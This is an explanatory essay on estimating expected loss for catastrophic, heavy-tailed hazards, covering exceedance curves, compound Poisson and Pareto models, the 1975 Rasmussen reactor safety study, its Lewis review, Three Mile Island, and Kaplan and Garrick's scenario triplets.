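# Estimating expected harm when catastrophic losses have no clear upper bound

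## Frequency, consequence and expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm that a hazard does over a period, usually a year. An analyst computes it by multiplying the frequency of each kind of event by the damage it does, then adding the products. Insurers use the result to set premiums, and engineers use it to compare dams, chemical plants and reactors. The calculation works well where events are common and their damage varies little. It gets much harder, and sometimes fails, where a few enormous losses could outweigh all the others and nobody knows how large the largest could be. Earthquakes, pandemics, wars and nuclear accidents raise that problem. So does frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), which has no record of very large losses.

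### Events, frequencies and probabilities

Risk analysts have never agreed on their vocabulary. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) says in its glossary that several attempts to create a single set of definitions have failed. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an open engineering textbook, lists eleven formal definitions of "risk" from the social sciences, including the probability of an undesired consequence, the seriousness of the worst consequence, and the variance of all consequences. Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about which activity is riskier, a problem that narrower terms mostly avoid.

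An event is an occurrence such as a system failure, an earthquake or the outbreak of a pandemic. Its consequence, or severity, is the size of the resulting loss in a stated unit, such as deaths or euros. Frequency is the expected number of events of a given kind per unit of time. Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is.

Frequency and probability are easy to confuse, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists both among the terms that people in its field misuse. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability as a degree of confidence. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence one would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less, blindfolded, from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. One can therefore assign a probability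 to an event that has never happened. One can also be unsure about a frequency, believing for instance that a dam of some type fails about once in 10,000 years but having little confidence in that figure.

For rare events, the annual frequency and the probability of at least one event in a year are nearly equal. If events arrive independently at a frequency of 0.01 a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 0.00995. A frequency of 1,000 a year cannot be a probability, because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

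If scenario number i has an annual probability pᵢ and a loss dᵢ, its expected loss is pᵢ × dᵢ, and the total over n scenarios is

expected loss = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

in deaths per year, euros per year, or whatever unit the losses have.

### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows how often losses of at least a given size occur. Kaplan and Garrick build one by listing the scenarios in order of increasing damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario backwards. This produces a descending staircase, which they smooth into a "risk curve". When the loss is a number of deaths, engineers usually call the graph an f-N curve. The best-known early examples come from the American reactor safety study of 1975, the Rasmussen report.

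TU Delft's *Risk Curve* works through an example with two possible accidents that cannot both happen. One would kill 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 a year. The other would kill 100 and has a probability of 0.001 a year. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2 deaths a year. On the curve, the chance of exceeding a given death toll is 0.011 for tolls below 10, 0.001 for tolls from 10 to just under 100, and zero from 100 up. The area under the curve is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001, which is also 0.2.

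The two sums have to agree, because they measure the same shape. Cut the staircase into horizontal slabs and each slab belongs to one accident, with the accident's probability as its height and the death toll as its length. Cut it vertically and the area is the chance of exceeding each level of loss, added up over all levels. For a loss X that can take any value from zero upwards, the identity is

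E[X] = ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from 0 to ∞

where E[X] is the mean of X and P(X > x) is the chance that X exceeds x. There is a trap here for anyone reading published curves. Most of them have logarithmic scales on both axes, and on such a graph the visible area is no guide to the expected loss. The strip between 100,000 and 1 million deaths looks as wide as the strip between 1 and 10, but it is really 100,000 times as wide.

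The table below uses figures from *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper that assumes at most one hurricane strikes per year. The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability.

| Hurricane | Annual probability | Loss | Chance of at least this loss | Return period (years) | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.003 | 15,000,000 | 0.003 | 333 | 45,000 |
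| Category 4 | 0.006 | 8,000,000 | 0.009 | 111 | 48,000 |
| Category 3 | 0.011 | 5,000,000 | 0.020 | 50 | 55,000 |
| Category 2 | 0.030 | 3,000,000 | 0.050 | 20 | 90,000 |
| Category 1 | 0.040 | 1,000,000 | 0.090 | 11 | 40,000 |

The expected loss is 278,000 a year. The strongest storm is less than a tenth as likely as the weakest but still contributes more to that total. The paper's exceedance probabilities are slightly lower (0.0873 in the bottom row) because it combines the storms as if they struck independently, which conflicts with its assumption of at most one hurricane a year. Only the summed probabilities shown here give an area of exactly 278,000. If an analyst has only a few points on the curve, software can connect them and estimate the area with the trapezoid rule, as RiskScape's *Hazard-based probabilistic models* describes.

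When several events can strike in one year, insurers draw two curves. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the year's largest single loss exceeds a given size, and the aggregate curve does the same for the year's total. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* simulates ten years with ten losses each, and in the worst year the largest loss is about 3,331 and the total about 7,092. Expected annual loss is the area under the aggregate curve. The area under the occurrence curve is only the average of the year's largest loss, though the difference is negligible when a second event in the same year is very unlikely. Safety engineers often plot the yearly frequency of events above each size instead, and the area under that curve is also the expected annual loss.

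### Random counts and random sizes

A list of scenarios gives each loss a fixed size. Actuaries more often treat both the number of events and the size of each loss as random, in what *Aggregate Loss Models*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, presents as the collective risk model. Let N be the number of events in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on their losses. The year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

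The losses are independent draws from one distribution, and their sizes do not depend on the number of events, N. In the compound Poisson model, the standard version, N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of exactly n events in a year is e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!, and the mean and variance of N both equal λ.

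The mean of S follows quickly. If N were known, the expected total would be N × E[X], and averaging over N gives

E[S] = λ × E[X]

This is frequency times mean severity. The variance has two parts. Scatter in the sizes of the losses contributes λ × Var(X), and scatter in the number of events contributes λ × E[X]². Since Var(X) + E[X]² is the same thing as E[X²], the mean of the squared loss, the two parts add up to

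Var(S) = λ × E[X²]

The variance depends on the square of the loss, so a loss ten times as large adds ten times as much to the mean and a hundred times as much to the variance.

One hazard causes 1,000 events a year, each killing one person. Another causes one event per million years, killing a billion people. Both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year (1,000 × 1 for the first and 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 for the second). The first has a variance of 1,000 × 1² = 1,000, so its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 32 deaths. The second has a variance of 10⁻⁶ × (10⁹)² = 10¹², so its standard deviation is 1,000,000 deaths. With yearly frequency on the vertical axis, the two hazards' curves are rectangles of equal area. The first is one death wide and 1,000 events high, and the second is a billion deaths wide and a millionth of an event high.

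The second hazard's average is also far harder to estimate from records. Averaging over T years divides the standard deviation by the square root of T, so ten years of records give the first hazard's average to within about 10 deaths. For the second hazard, it would take a million years of records to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 1,000, which is as large as the mean itself. A century of records would have a 99.99 per cent chance of containing no event and so giving an average of zero.

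The model's independence assumptions are convenient but often wrong. For example, a large earthquake can set off others. If events cluster in this way but their sizes remain unrelated to their number, the formula for the mean still holds, while the formula for the variance gives too low a value.

### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

Each death toll in that comparison was fixed, but the sizes of real catastrophes vary, often over many powers of ten. How fast the chance of a loss falls as the loss grows therefore matters most. A distribution in which it falls slowly has a heavy tail. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) describes two conventions for using the term. One requires that some moment of the distribution (the mean, the mean square and so on) be infinite, and a looser one requires only that the tail fall more slowly than an exponential.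 For catastrophes, it is more useful to define a heavy tail more narrowly, as one in which the chance of exceeding a loss falls roughly as a power of the loss.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, model the probability that a loss X exceeds x as P(X > x) = L(x) / x^α, where α is the tail exponent and L is a function that barely changes when a large enough x is doubled. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for every x above a smallest loss θ. With α = 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer. With α = 1 it is 10 times rarer, and with α = 0.7 only about 5 times.

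The area rule now gives the mean in two lines:

E[X] = θ + ∫ (θ/x)^α dx, with x running from θ to ∞

E[X] = αθ / (α − 1) if α > 1, and infinite if α ≤ 1

The area under the curve is finite only when α is greater than 1. This can be shown by dividing the area into bands, each running from some loss to ten times that loss. From one band to the next, the width grows tenfold and the height shrinks by a factor of 10^α, so the area changes by a factor of 10^(1−α). When α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below it, and the total approaches a finite limit. When α is 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. When α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it, so the total also grows without limit and the largest losses dominate it.

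The mean square is finite only when the tail is thinner still, with α above 2. A hazard with α = 1.5 therefore has a finite expected loss but an infinite variance in the compound Poisson model.

Infinite means can arise from simple calculations. Dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a result that exceeds x with probability 1/x, which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and an infinite mean. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α for real losses. These are 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, about 0.7 for some wind catastrophes and 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. The estimates call for some caution because α is difficult to fit to a short record. In one study of banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had an estimate below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95 per cent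 level.

### What "no clear upper bound" can mean

When someone says a catastrophic loss has no clear upper bound, they may mean that the model that best fits the data has no finite mean. Yet an insurer cannot lose more money than exists. Chen and Wang raise this puzzle and answer that infinite-mean models are useful because they fit the data better in many cases. A finite average does not rule out such a model, because the average of a finite record is always finite and may keep climbing as the record grows. A good fit does not prove the model right either, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes in a footnote. One can always make the mean finite by capping the loss or thinning the tail, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary or mislead.

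A second possibility is that a maximum exists but lies far beyond experience. A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, and with any such cap the expected loss is finite whatever the value of α. Kaplan and Garrick mark a "maximum possible damage" at the right of their risk curve, where the curve drops away. But the maximum is hard to estimate. The deadliest tropical cyclone to strike the US mainland between 1851 and 2010, the Galveston hurricane of 1900, killed at least 8,000 people, which hardly shows that 80,000 deaths are impossible. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains that because records of extreme losses are so sparse, catastrophe modellers start from the physical science of the hazard instead of relying on past claims alone. Their estimate of the maximum therefore depends on how accurate that science is.

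The bound can also be unclear because people disagree about what to count. The Society for Risk Analysis uses the term "normative ambiguity" for differing views about which values deserve protection. According to the NRC, economic models of reactor accidents include direct costs such as evacuation and condemned crops, but only some add litigation, disaster relief and lost regional business. There is a similar dispute about cancers from low doses of radiation. Most assessments assume that the risk rises in proportion to the dose with no safe threshold, while others reject that assumption. This dispute is about biology more than values, but it also affects how many deaths are included in the total. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, the total would depend on whether one counts the people who would otherwise have been born later, and a longer record of events would not settle that question.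 Kaplan and Garrick suggest keeping different kinds of damage separate, with deaths on one axis and property on another, so that the curve becomes a surface. The analyst then doesn't have to put a monetary value on lives, but someone still has to decide which kinds of damage to include.

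## How the Rasmussen report calculated the risk of reactor accidents

The Rasmussen report is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. In a PRA, analysts list the ways a system could fail, estimate the probability of each and work out the consequences. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ran it from day to day. The work began in the summer of 1972, lasted three years, involved about 60 people and cost four million dollars. The team had to estimate the risk rather than measure it, because American reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200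 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and none of their cores had melted.

### Why the AEC wanted probabilities

Earlier studies, such as WASH-740 of 1957, had estimated how much damage the worst accident could do, but had no sound method for estimating how often one would happen. Attempts to develop one had gone badly. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric (GE), which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and studying each separately. As Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), GE had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

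Later estimates varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two that the AEC obtained in the mid-1960s. One, based on limited operating data, was no more than one major accident in 500 years of operation. The other was a chance of between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year, so the first figure was at least 200,000 times the second. A few years later, GE put the chance of a particular failure of the emergency shutdown system at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called GE's numbers "fake probabilities".

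Better methods appeared in the 1960s, however. Bell Labs developed fault trees for the American missile programme in 1962. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer plotted the probability of accidents against the radioactive iodine they would release, and drew a line on the graph as a limit. He bent the line to make the limit stricter for large accidents, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

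The AEC also had political reasons for wanting a new study. It had shelved an update of WASH-740 that had produced alarming results, and when Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it, the agency refused and promised a new study instead. According to Wellock, the AEC's general manager hoped that the new report would "bury" the old one. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers, which later became the most heavily criticised part of the report. The written instructions of August 1972 were more modest, calling for "meaningful conclusions" about accident risks but stating that the results would be imprecise in some respects.

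### Event trees and fault trees

About 98 per cent of the radioactivity a reactor generates stays in the fuel as long as the fuel is cooled enough. A large release therefore requires the fuel to melt, which considerably narrowed the search for accidents that could cause one. The fuel can still melt after the reactor is switched off, because radioactive decay produces about 7 per cent of the previous power immediately after shutdown.

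Rasmussen's team looked for initiating events that could leave the fuel without enough cooling. Some were losses of coolant, through anything from a half-inch hole to the complete break of a pipe three feet wide. The rest were "transients", which upset the balance between the heat the fuel produces and the heat the cooling system removes. Each plant had about ten transients a year, nearly all harmless.

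An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence. The team's simplified example begins with a large pipe break and then considers electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and the building itself. Four systems with two outcomes each give 16 sequences. But the other three systems can't work without power, so the eight sequences in which power fails count as one, leaving nine.

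The team then needed a probability for each failure. Complex safety systems had rarely failed as a whole, so the team used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the smaller failures that could cause it. In one example, the safety systems lose power if they lose either alternating current, which supplies the energy, or direct current, which runs the controls, so an "OR" gate joins the two losses. If each has a probability of 0.001, the chance of losing power is very nearly their sum, 0.002.

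One level down, an "AND" gate joins two failures, because the plant loses alternating current only if both the outside grid and its diesel generators fail. If the two failures are independent and have invented probabilities of 0.02 for the grid and 0.05 for the diesels, the probability of losing alternating current is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The analyst continues down to parts that have failure records, such as valves and pumps.

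Now suppose there is a 0.001 probability that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both the grid and the diesels. The chance of losing alternating current doubles to about 0.002, and the chance of losing all power rises to 0.003. A second set of diesels would reduce the 0.001 that comes from independent failures, but not the 0.001 that comes from the shared cause. Engineers call a failure with a shared cause a common-mode or common-cause failure. Overlooking such failures can easily make the calculated probabilities absurdly small.

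The table below works through a short event tree using invented numbers chosen for convenience. Pipes break once in 10,000 years, and power then fails with a probability of 0.002. If there is power, emergency cooling and the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the air each fail with a probability of 0.01.

| What happens after the pipe break | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
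| Power and cooling work | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | No melting |
| Cooling fails, sprays work | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Core melts, smaller release |
| Cooling and sprays fail separately | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Core melts, large release |
| Power fails | 0.0001 × 0.002 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Core melts, large release |

The core melts 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, and about a sixth of those melts lead to a large release. Nearly all the large releases come from the loss of power, which disables both the cooling and the sprays. An analyst who knew only that each system fails about 1.2 per cent of the time, and treated the failures as independent, would calculate 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ large releases a year, which is about 15 times too low.

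Rasmussen's team searched for such dependencies throughout its trees and still described them as the most uncertain area of the study. The component data were also rough, because nuclear plants had too little operating experience and the team had to borrow failure rates from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. It gave most rates an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and a few a factor of 1,000. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty in a whole system's failure probability. The team reported that its estimates closely matched experience wherever measured values existed. That is reassuring about single systems, but the comparison could not test the long combinations of failures that lead to a disaster.

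### From a melted core to deaths and property damage

Many accident sequences end similarly, so the team sorted them into release categories by the composition, timing and location of the release. The release depended heavily on how the containment building failed. A molten core would usually take half a day to a day to melt through the base of a large building, and the ground would then filter out most of the radioactivity. A steam explosion inside the reactor vessel could break the building open much sooner, but the team thought this unlikely.

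The team next calculated how each release would drift and disperse, using 90 starting times from a year of hourly weather records at six typical sites. Census data for 68 sites, in use or planned, showed how many people lived in each of 16 directions around the reactor. The team assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would evacuate at speeds based on real evacuations. It then estimated deaths from the radiation doses, assuming that half of those exposed to 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would die within a year.

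The report calculated the probability of each outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the release, the weather and the exposed population. In the invented example, large releases occur 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. Dividing that by 90 weather samples and 16 wind directions gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year for each combination. If one combination killed 500 people, it would add 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths a year to the expected loss. Rasmussen's team did this for 140,000 combinations.

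Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that they are independent. The team considered the objection that a violent storm might cause an accident, and replied that such a storm would also dilute the radioactivity very quickly. It did not include sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability.

The team reported early deaths, early illnesses, delayed health effects and property damage separately because people did not agree on the monetary value of a life.

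### One formula and several curves

The team defined risk as frequency times magnitude, which is the expected loss. It used car accidents as an example. Americans had about 15 million of them in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, which gives 50,000 deaths a year. Dividing by a population of 200 million gives a risk of one in 4,000 per person per year.

In the same chapter, the team acknowledged that the formula treats one death every year and 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years as equal, although society views the single large accident less favourably. The team therefore presented its main results as a set of exceedance curves, one for each kind of damage, rather than only as an average.

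According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the study, a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. With the 100 reactors that the AEC expected by about 1980, the chance of a meltdown would be one in 200 each year. Outside the plant, most meltdowns would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million in damage. The chance per reactor-year was one in 3 million for at least 10 early deaths, one in 10 million for at least 100, and one in 100 million for at least 1,000. The worst accident in the calculations caused 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion. The largest property loss was $14 billion, at about the same probability.

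Joining these points with straight lines on logarithmic axes and multiplying by 100 reactors gives a rough expected loss of about 0.005 early deaths a year from accidents that kill at least 10 people, or one death every 200 years on average. Accidents that kill at least 1,000 make up 3 per cent of those accidents but cause more than a third of the deaths.

The summary set the reactors beside other dangers in the United States:

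| Hazard | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Tornado | 1 in 5 years | Very small |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
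| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The team did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable, but readers can easily use its table to do so. The table counts only deaths that follow soon after the accident. The team said it left out later deaths because it had no data on the delayed effects of the other disasters. This omission matters far more for radiation than for an aeroplane crash. At a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the curve for early deaths is still below 10, while the estimate for latent cancers is 170 a year, with most appearing over a few decades. The comparison with meteorites therefore leaves out most of the harm, although the summary does give the cancer figure, beside a normal rate of 17,000 a year among the 10 million people who might be exposed.

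### The Lewis review

The AEC circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. By the time the final version appeared in October 1975, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory duties to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Opponents of nuclear power thought the study was biased, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's reliance on it.

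That year Congressman Morris Udall held hearings and told the commission that many people believed the report had exaggerated the certainty of its conclusions. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The commission instead appointed seven experts, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reported their findings in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

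In the passage that Bartel quotes, the reviewers credited the study with making reactor safety "more rational" and with showing how to calculate the risk of accident sequences for which data exist. Their main complaint was about the error bands. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had, in general, greatly understated the uncertainties. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

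The summary gave an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities of nuclear accidents and a factor of 4 for their consequences. An error in the width of such a range can change the expected loss even if the central estimate is right. Suppose that the central estimate of a frequency is the median of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the shape that Rasmussen's team gave to its component failure rates. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the true frequency is more than 5 times the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that it is more than 50 times the median, the mean is 17 times the median, and the expected loss rises in proportion to the mean.

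The reviewers also found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, which can defeat several safety systems at once. In March 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could no longer monitor the reactor normally and had to make emergency repairs to the equipment they needed to shut it down safely. Rasmussen's team had time to add an estimate for such a fire to an appendix, but a full method for calculating fire risk came only later.

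The reviewers also doubted the accuracy of the weather model and thought the evacuation model was too optimistic, which would make the estimated death toll too low. The team had considered only reactors at full power, and had extended its results from two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, to 100. The team argued that this extrapolation would overstate the risk, since newer plants met stricter requirements. The reviewers also considered the peer review weak, complaining that the team had evaded some valid criticisms and that the report was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it.

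They were harshest about the executive summary, which they thought claimed far more than the main report could support. When the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, presented early results to Congress in 1974, she likened the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind twice in a row at poker. Unlike the poker odds, which can be calculated exactly from the cards in a deck, the reactor figure depended on thousands of uncertain judgements.

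In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It stated that the summary did not adequately convey the full consequences of accidents or how uncertain their probabilities were, and that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. It still thought the study offered important insights. The Washington Post reported in its headline that the commission had called the report "unreliable", which was harsher than the commission's statement.

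Some specialists thought the correction had gone too far. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that Rasmussen's numbers could be too low by at most a factor of 4, and that his mean was most likely 12 times too high. The company had helped quantify the Reactor Safety Study's fault trees, so it was partly defending its own work. Even so, it agreed with Lewis that the error bars were too small, and estimated the factor at 13.

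### Three Mile Island and the case for the method

On 28 March 1979, two months after the commission's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps feeding the secondary cooling system failed, and a maintenance error prevented the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and they later shut down pumps it needed.

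Engineers call this a small-break loss of coolant. Safety rules had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, after which the pressure drops and automatic systems can flood the core with low-pressure pumps. In a small break the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps, and more depends on the operators. Rasmussen's team had found that small breaks, human error and common causes contributed more to the risk than the large-pipe ruptures that designers had planned for.

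This restored much of the study's reputation, although it had not predicted the accident in detail. Three Mile Island had a different design from Surry, and the team had not listed a sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because of a misleading instrument. The team had expected the containment building to hold after severe core damage of this kind, and the release was small. The accident did not confirm the figure of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies less than a 2 per cent chance of a meltdown in the three and a half years after the report appeared, even with 100 reactors running.

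The accident supported the use of PRA to find weak points. Wellock points out that the most surprising result in 1974 was how likely a meltdown seemed. The draft put the chance at one in 17,000, when regulators had been used to thinking in terms of one in a million. The study also showed the importance of a complete loss of electric power at a plant, though the commission did not issue a rule about it until 1988. Levine used the results to argue that some existing regulations were too strict and others too weak.

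A ranking of accident sequences can be useful even when the estimate of total risk is wrong. If every frequency in the study were ten times too low, the ranking would be the same. The ranking fails if the analysts left out a sequence, or if their errors are much larger for some causes than for others. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He had seen four decades of later work by then, but he had also directed the commission's research on the subject.

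### Reactor studies after 1979

Most of the later research dealt with gaps the reviewers had identified. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory developed methods for earthquakes, and Sandia did the same for fires and human error. German analysts applied Rasmussen's techniques to the Biblis plant and got similar results. By 1984 an American industry programme had concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely and that their consequences were smaller than earlier studies had predicted. The industry had set up the programme hoping to prevent new regulations, so these conclusions deserve less weight than the data.

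The commission published the main successor to the Rasmussen report, NUREG-1150, in December 1990. It covered five plants instead of two and drew on 15 more years of research and operating experience. It also included accidents started by earthquakes and floods. According to Bartel, the results were similar to those of 1975 but showed that the plants were somewhat safer.

In the new study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still described overall risk as the product of accident frequencies and consequences, but the process changed a good deal. The commission published a draft in 1987, and comments on it led the analysts to substantially revise both the calculations and the report. A second draft followed in 1989, and two separate groups reviewed it. One was a committee of American and foreign experts that the commission formed to check whether the methods and conclusions reflected current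 knowledge.

In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. It kept the older engineering rules, which require several independent layers of protection no matter how small the calculated risk is. A 1998 guide explained how plant owners could use PRA to support changes to their licences, and a 2004 guide explained how to judge whether a PRA was good enough for the purpose.

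## What a single expected-loss figure leaves out

Rasmussen's team defined risk as frequency times magnitude but published its main results as curves. Three years after the Lewis review, Kaplan and Garrick rejected the definition itself because they found "probability times consequence" misleading. They preferred "probability and consequence". Multiplying the two gives a rare disaster the same risk as a frequent minor accident whenever their products match, and they thought the two were clearly not the same. Other critics went further and argued that the product is useless for decisions when the probability is very low.

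### Triplets, curves and families of curves

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it does. The risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Reducing the list of scenarios to an exceedance curve removes the information about which scenario causes which loss, and reducing the curve to an expected loss also removes how the losses are spread.

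Kaplan and Garrick thought that even a single exceedance curve was not enough, because analysts rarely know the true frequencies. They explained this with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is one number, but the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses could take a range of values, some more probable than others. The average of that range is the probability of heads on the next toss, but nobody can recover the range from that average. Each accident scenario should likewise have a range of possible frequencies, with a probability attached to each, which turns the single curve into a family of curves. If an analyst labels one of them "90 per cent", she is 90 per cent confident that losses of each size or greater happen no more often than that curve indicates.

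Suppose engineers are sure that reactors of design A melt down once in 10,000 reactor-years on average. They are 99 per cent confident that design B never melts down, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw that would cause a meltdown every 100 reactor-years. The expected frequency is one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years for both designs, so if the damage from a meltdown is the same, the expected loss is too. A country that builds 100 reactors of design A should expect about one meltdown a century. If it builds 100 of design B, it will probably have none, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it will have about one every year. Building more reactors doesn't average out the uncertainty about design B, because they would all share the flaw. There is also a good reason to build a few reactors of design B and wait, since their record would gradually reveal whether the flaw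 exists. Waiting has no such benefit for design A, because its meltdown rate is already known.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) restated the definition as the "complete" set of triplets, meaning all possible scenarios or at least all the important ones. He also advised analysts to start by describing the scenario in which everything goes as planned.

When evidence is scarce, two rational people who share it can arrive at different families of curves, because the result depends heavily on what each believed beforehand. Kaplan and Garrick's claim that they must arrive at the same family is too optimistic in such cases. Aven adds in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* that a full analysis is impossible in practice, because it would need a probability distribution covering every model and every parameter. Analysts therefore choose a few parameters, and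 the curves show only part of the uncertainty.

Aven also worries about the assumptions behind a probability. He imagines an analyst in the 1970s who estimates a 1 per cent chance that a diver on offshore oil projects will develop health problems within 30 years. The estimate was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but many divers later had severe health problems. A family of curves would have helped only if the analyst had realised how little anyone understood about the effects of diving.

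### Scenarios nobody has thought of

A finite list of scenarios cannot cover the unlimited number of things that can go wrong. Critics of the Rasmussen report said they would never trust it for this reason, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but not the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. Whatever a country does instead also has risks, and the list of those risks will be incomplete too.

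This reply is only partly convincing. Every list is incomplete, but the gaps need not be equally large. By 1975, people had burned coal for centuries but had run large reactors for only about two decades, so they had more reason to expect surprises from reactors.

Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding one more row to the list, for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. This makes the list logically complete, but the analyst must then give the extra row a probability. They pointed out that there is always some evidence about this, since no such scenario has happened yet. If unlisted accidents happen φ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). To apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, the analyst multiplies the initial probability of each possible φ by this number, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

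American plants had roughly 200 reactor-years of experience when Rasmussen's team did its work. A record of that length without an unlisted accident is good evidence that such accidents are not frequent, but it barely helps to distinguish between low frequencies. If an analyst initially considers frequencies of one in 100 and one in 10,000 per reactor-year equally likely, the record lowers the probability of the higher frequency from 50 to 12 per cent. If the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in a million, that probability falls only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

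The method also miscounts surprises. Kaplan and Garrick say that if an unlisted scenario had happened, the analyst would have added it to the list. The extra row for unlisted scenarios therefore always shows zero past accidents. Rasmussen's team, for example, had not listed the sequence that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. After 1979 any analyst would list it, and the count of unlisted accidents would return to zero. A fairer test would count how often accidents happened that analysts had not listed beforehand.

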